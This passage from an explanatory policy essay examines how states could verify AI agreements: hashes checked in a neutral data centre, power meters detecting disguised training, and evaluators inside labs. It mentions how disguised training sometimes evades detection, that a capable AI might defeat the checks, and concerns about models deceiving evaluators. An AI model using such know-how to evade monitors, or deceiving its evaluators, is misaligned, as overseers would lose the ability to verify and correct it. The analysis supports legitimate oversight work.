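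*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, July 2025), a working paper whose authors include several RAND researchers, describes six ways states might verify compliance with rules on what data centres do. Three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on these fairly quickly, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. The other three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round these until engineers solve a long list of problems.

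Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They think engineers could build and install devices outside the chips within months, whereas new features inside the chips would take years to spread. Their plan uses hashes, the kind of short code that Anthropic published for unrepaired flaws:

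1. As a data centre works, trusted equipment records hashes of the data and programs it uses.
2. Later, the inspected state submits the real data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. The neutral centre recalculates the hashes to check that the data is genuine.
4. The centre runs the other side's tests, which can also stay secret, and reports only whether the data passed.

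As in the warhead scheme, the inspectors learn the answer to their question and little else. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a small existing version in which Anthropic, AISI and the nonprofit OpenMined ran code they had all inspected on data each kept private. The demonstration used security features in existing chips. Harack thinks these are probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against an attack by the United States or China.

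Work in 2026 has concentrated on the equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world without relying on a chip that both sides must trust. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter can detect training disguised as ordinary use, catching most long runs within a day. The best disguise went undetected for a day about one time in seven, but it nearly doubled the computing power needed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), from November, so far only measures the current that a single Nvidia chip draws during different kinds of work.

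These results are encouraging, but no government has yet agreed to install the equipment. A working system would also raise false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out. If each of 200 data centres set one off every 100 days, officials would have two to investigate every day. They would probably have to send inspectors, which brings back the problem that inspectors see too much. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares, seven include on-site inspectors, while only four include verification devices on or near the chips.

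Even a perfect record of computing would leave out a lot. Baker and colleagues concentrate on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their approach would miss a breakthrough that needed far fewer. They also caution that a model can pass the agreed tests and still be dangerous if the tests measure the wrong thing. A very capable AI might also defeat the checks.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

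To address the problem of internal models, Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators in the companies that build them. Evaluators would have the same level of access as employees while a model was still in training, and would check whether it had crossed agreed danger thresholds, the China technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh suggest the same in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, with METR as their example, because evaluators who report on unreleased models shorten the lag.

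Such evaluators need no new technology, and they can ask about research methods, which power meters cannot detect. American companies could therefore use them to check on each other fairly soon. The main weakness is that a company may be able to remove evidence from the published report, as Anthropic could when METR evaluated it. But a pacing agreement would not need that evidence to be public. Competitors would mostly need to know whether a company had crossed a threshold, and a yes or no would reveal much less than a hundred-page report. They would also need to be sure that the company could not edit the answer or dismiss the evaluator for giving it.

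China has no equivalent. Zhao said China's binding rules apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then inspect its training data and algorithms, and some services must pass a security assessment before launch. The rules seem not to cover models that a company keeps to itself, and they may not cover models whose weights it publishes without offering a service. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists the dangers that worry Amodei, including models that improve themselves or deceive their evaluators, and recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and it gives outside evaluators no right to stay in a laboratory.

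Even if China changed its rules, it might not convince Washington. American officials would have little reason to believe a Chinese evaluator, working under Chinese law, who reported that a laboratory in Hangzhou had stopped. Beijing would have the same doubts about METR, an American organisation whose published findings an American company had edited. The two countries could admit each other's evaluators, but an evaluator with an employee's access to a training run would learn the methods that both sides most want to hide, which would be an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's problem.

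Politics makes checking harder. Amodei presented evaluators alongside measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China and restricting distillation. When asked about the calls to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would threaten American security, China's foreign ministry spokesman complained of threat narratives and "vicious competition". Zhao noted that the spokesman was replying to the framing and that Beijing had taken no position on any particular way of pacing.

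Evaluators could still help with a foreign rival if they supplied evidence it could check for itself. An American evaluator might confirm that the hashes a laboratory had recorded covered all its large training runs, and the neutral data centre could then test the models. Beijing would still have to take the evaluator's word that no large run was missing, but it could compare the laboratory's total with its own estimates of American computing power. The two governments would also have to agree on what the tests should measure, and could start doing so in the exchange of testing practices that Bessent has described.
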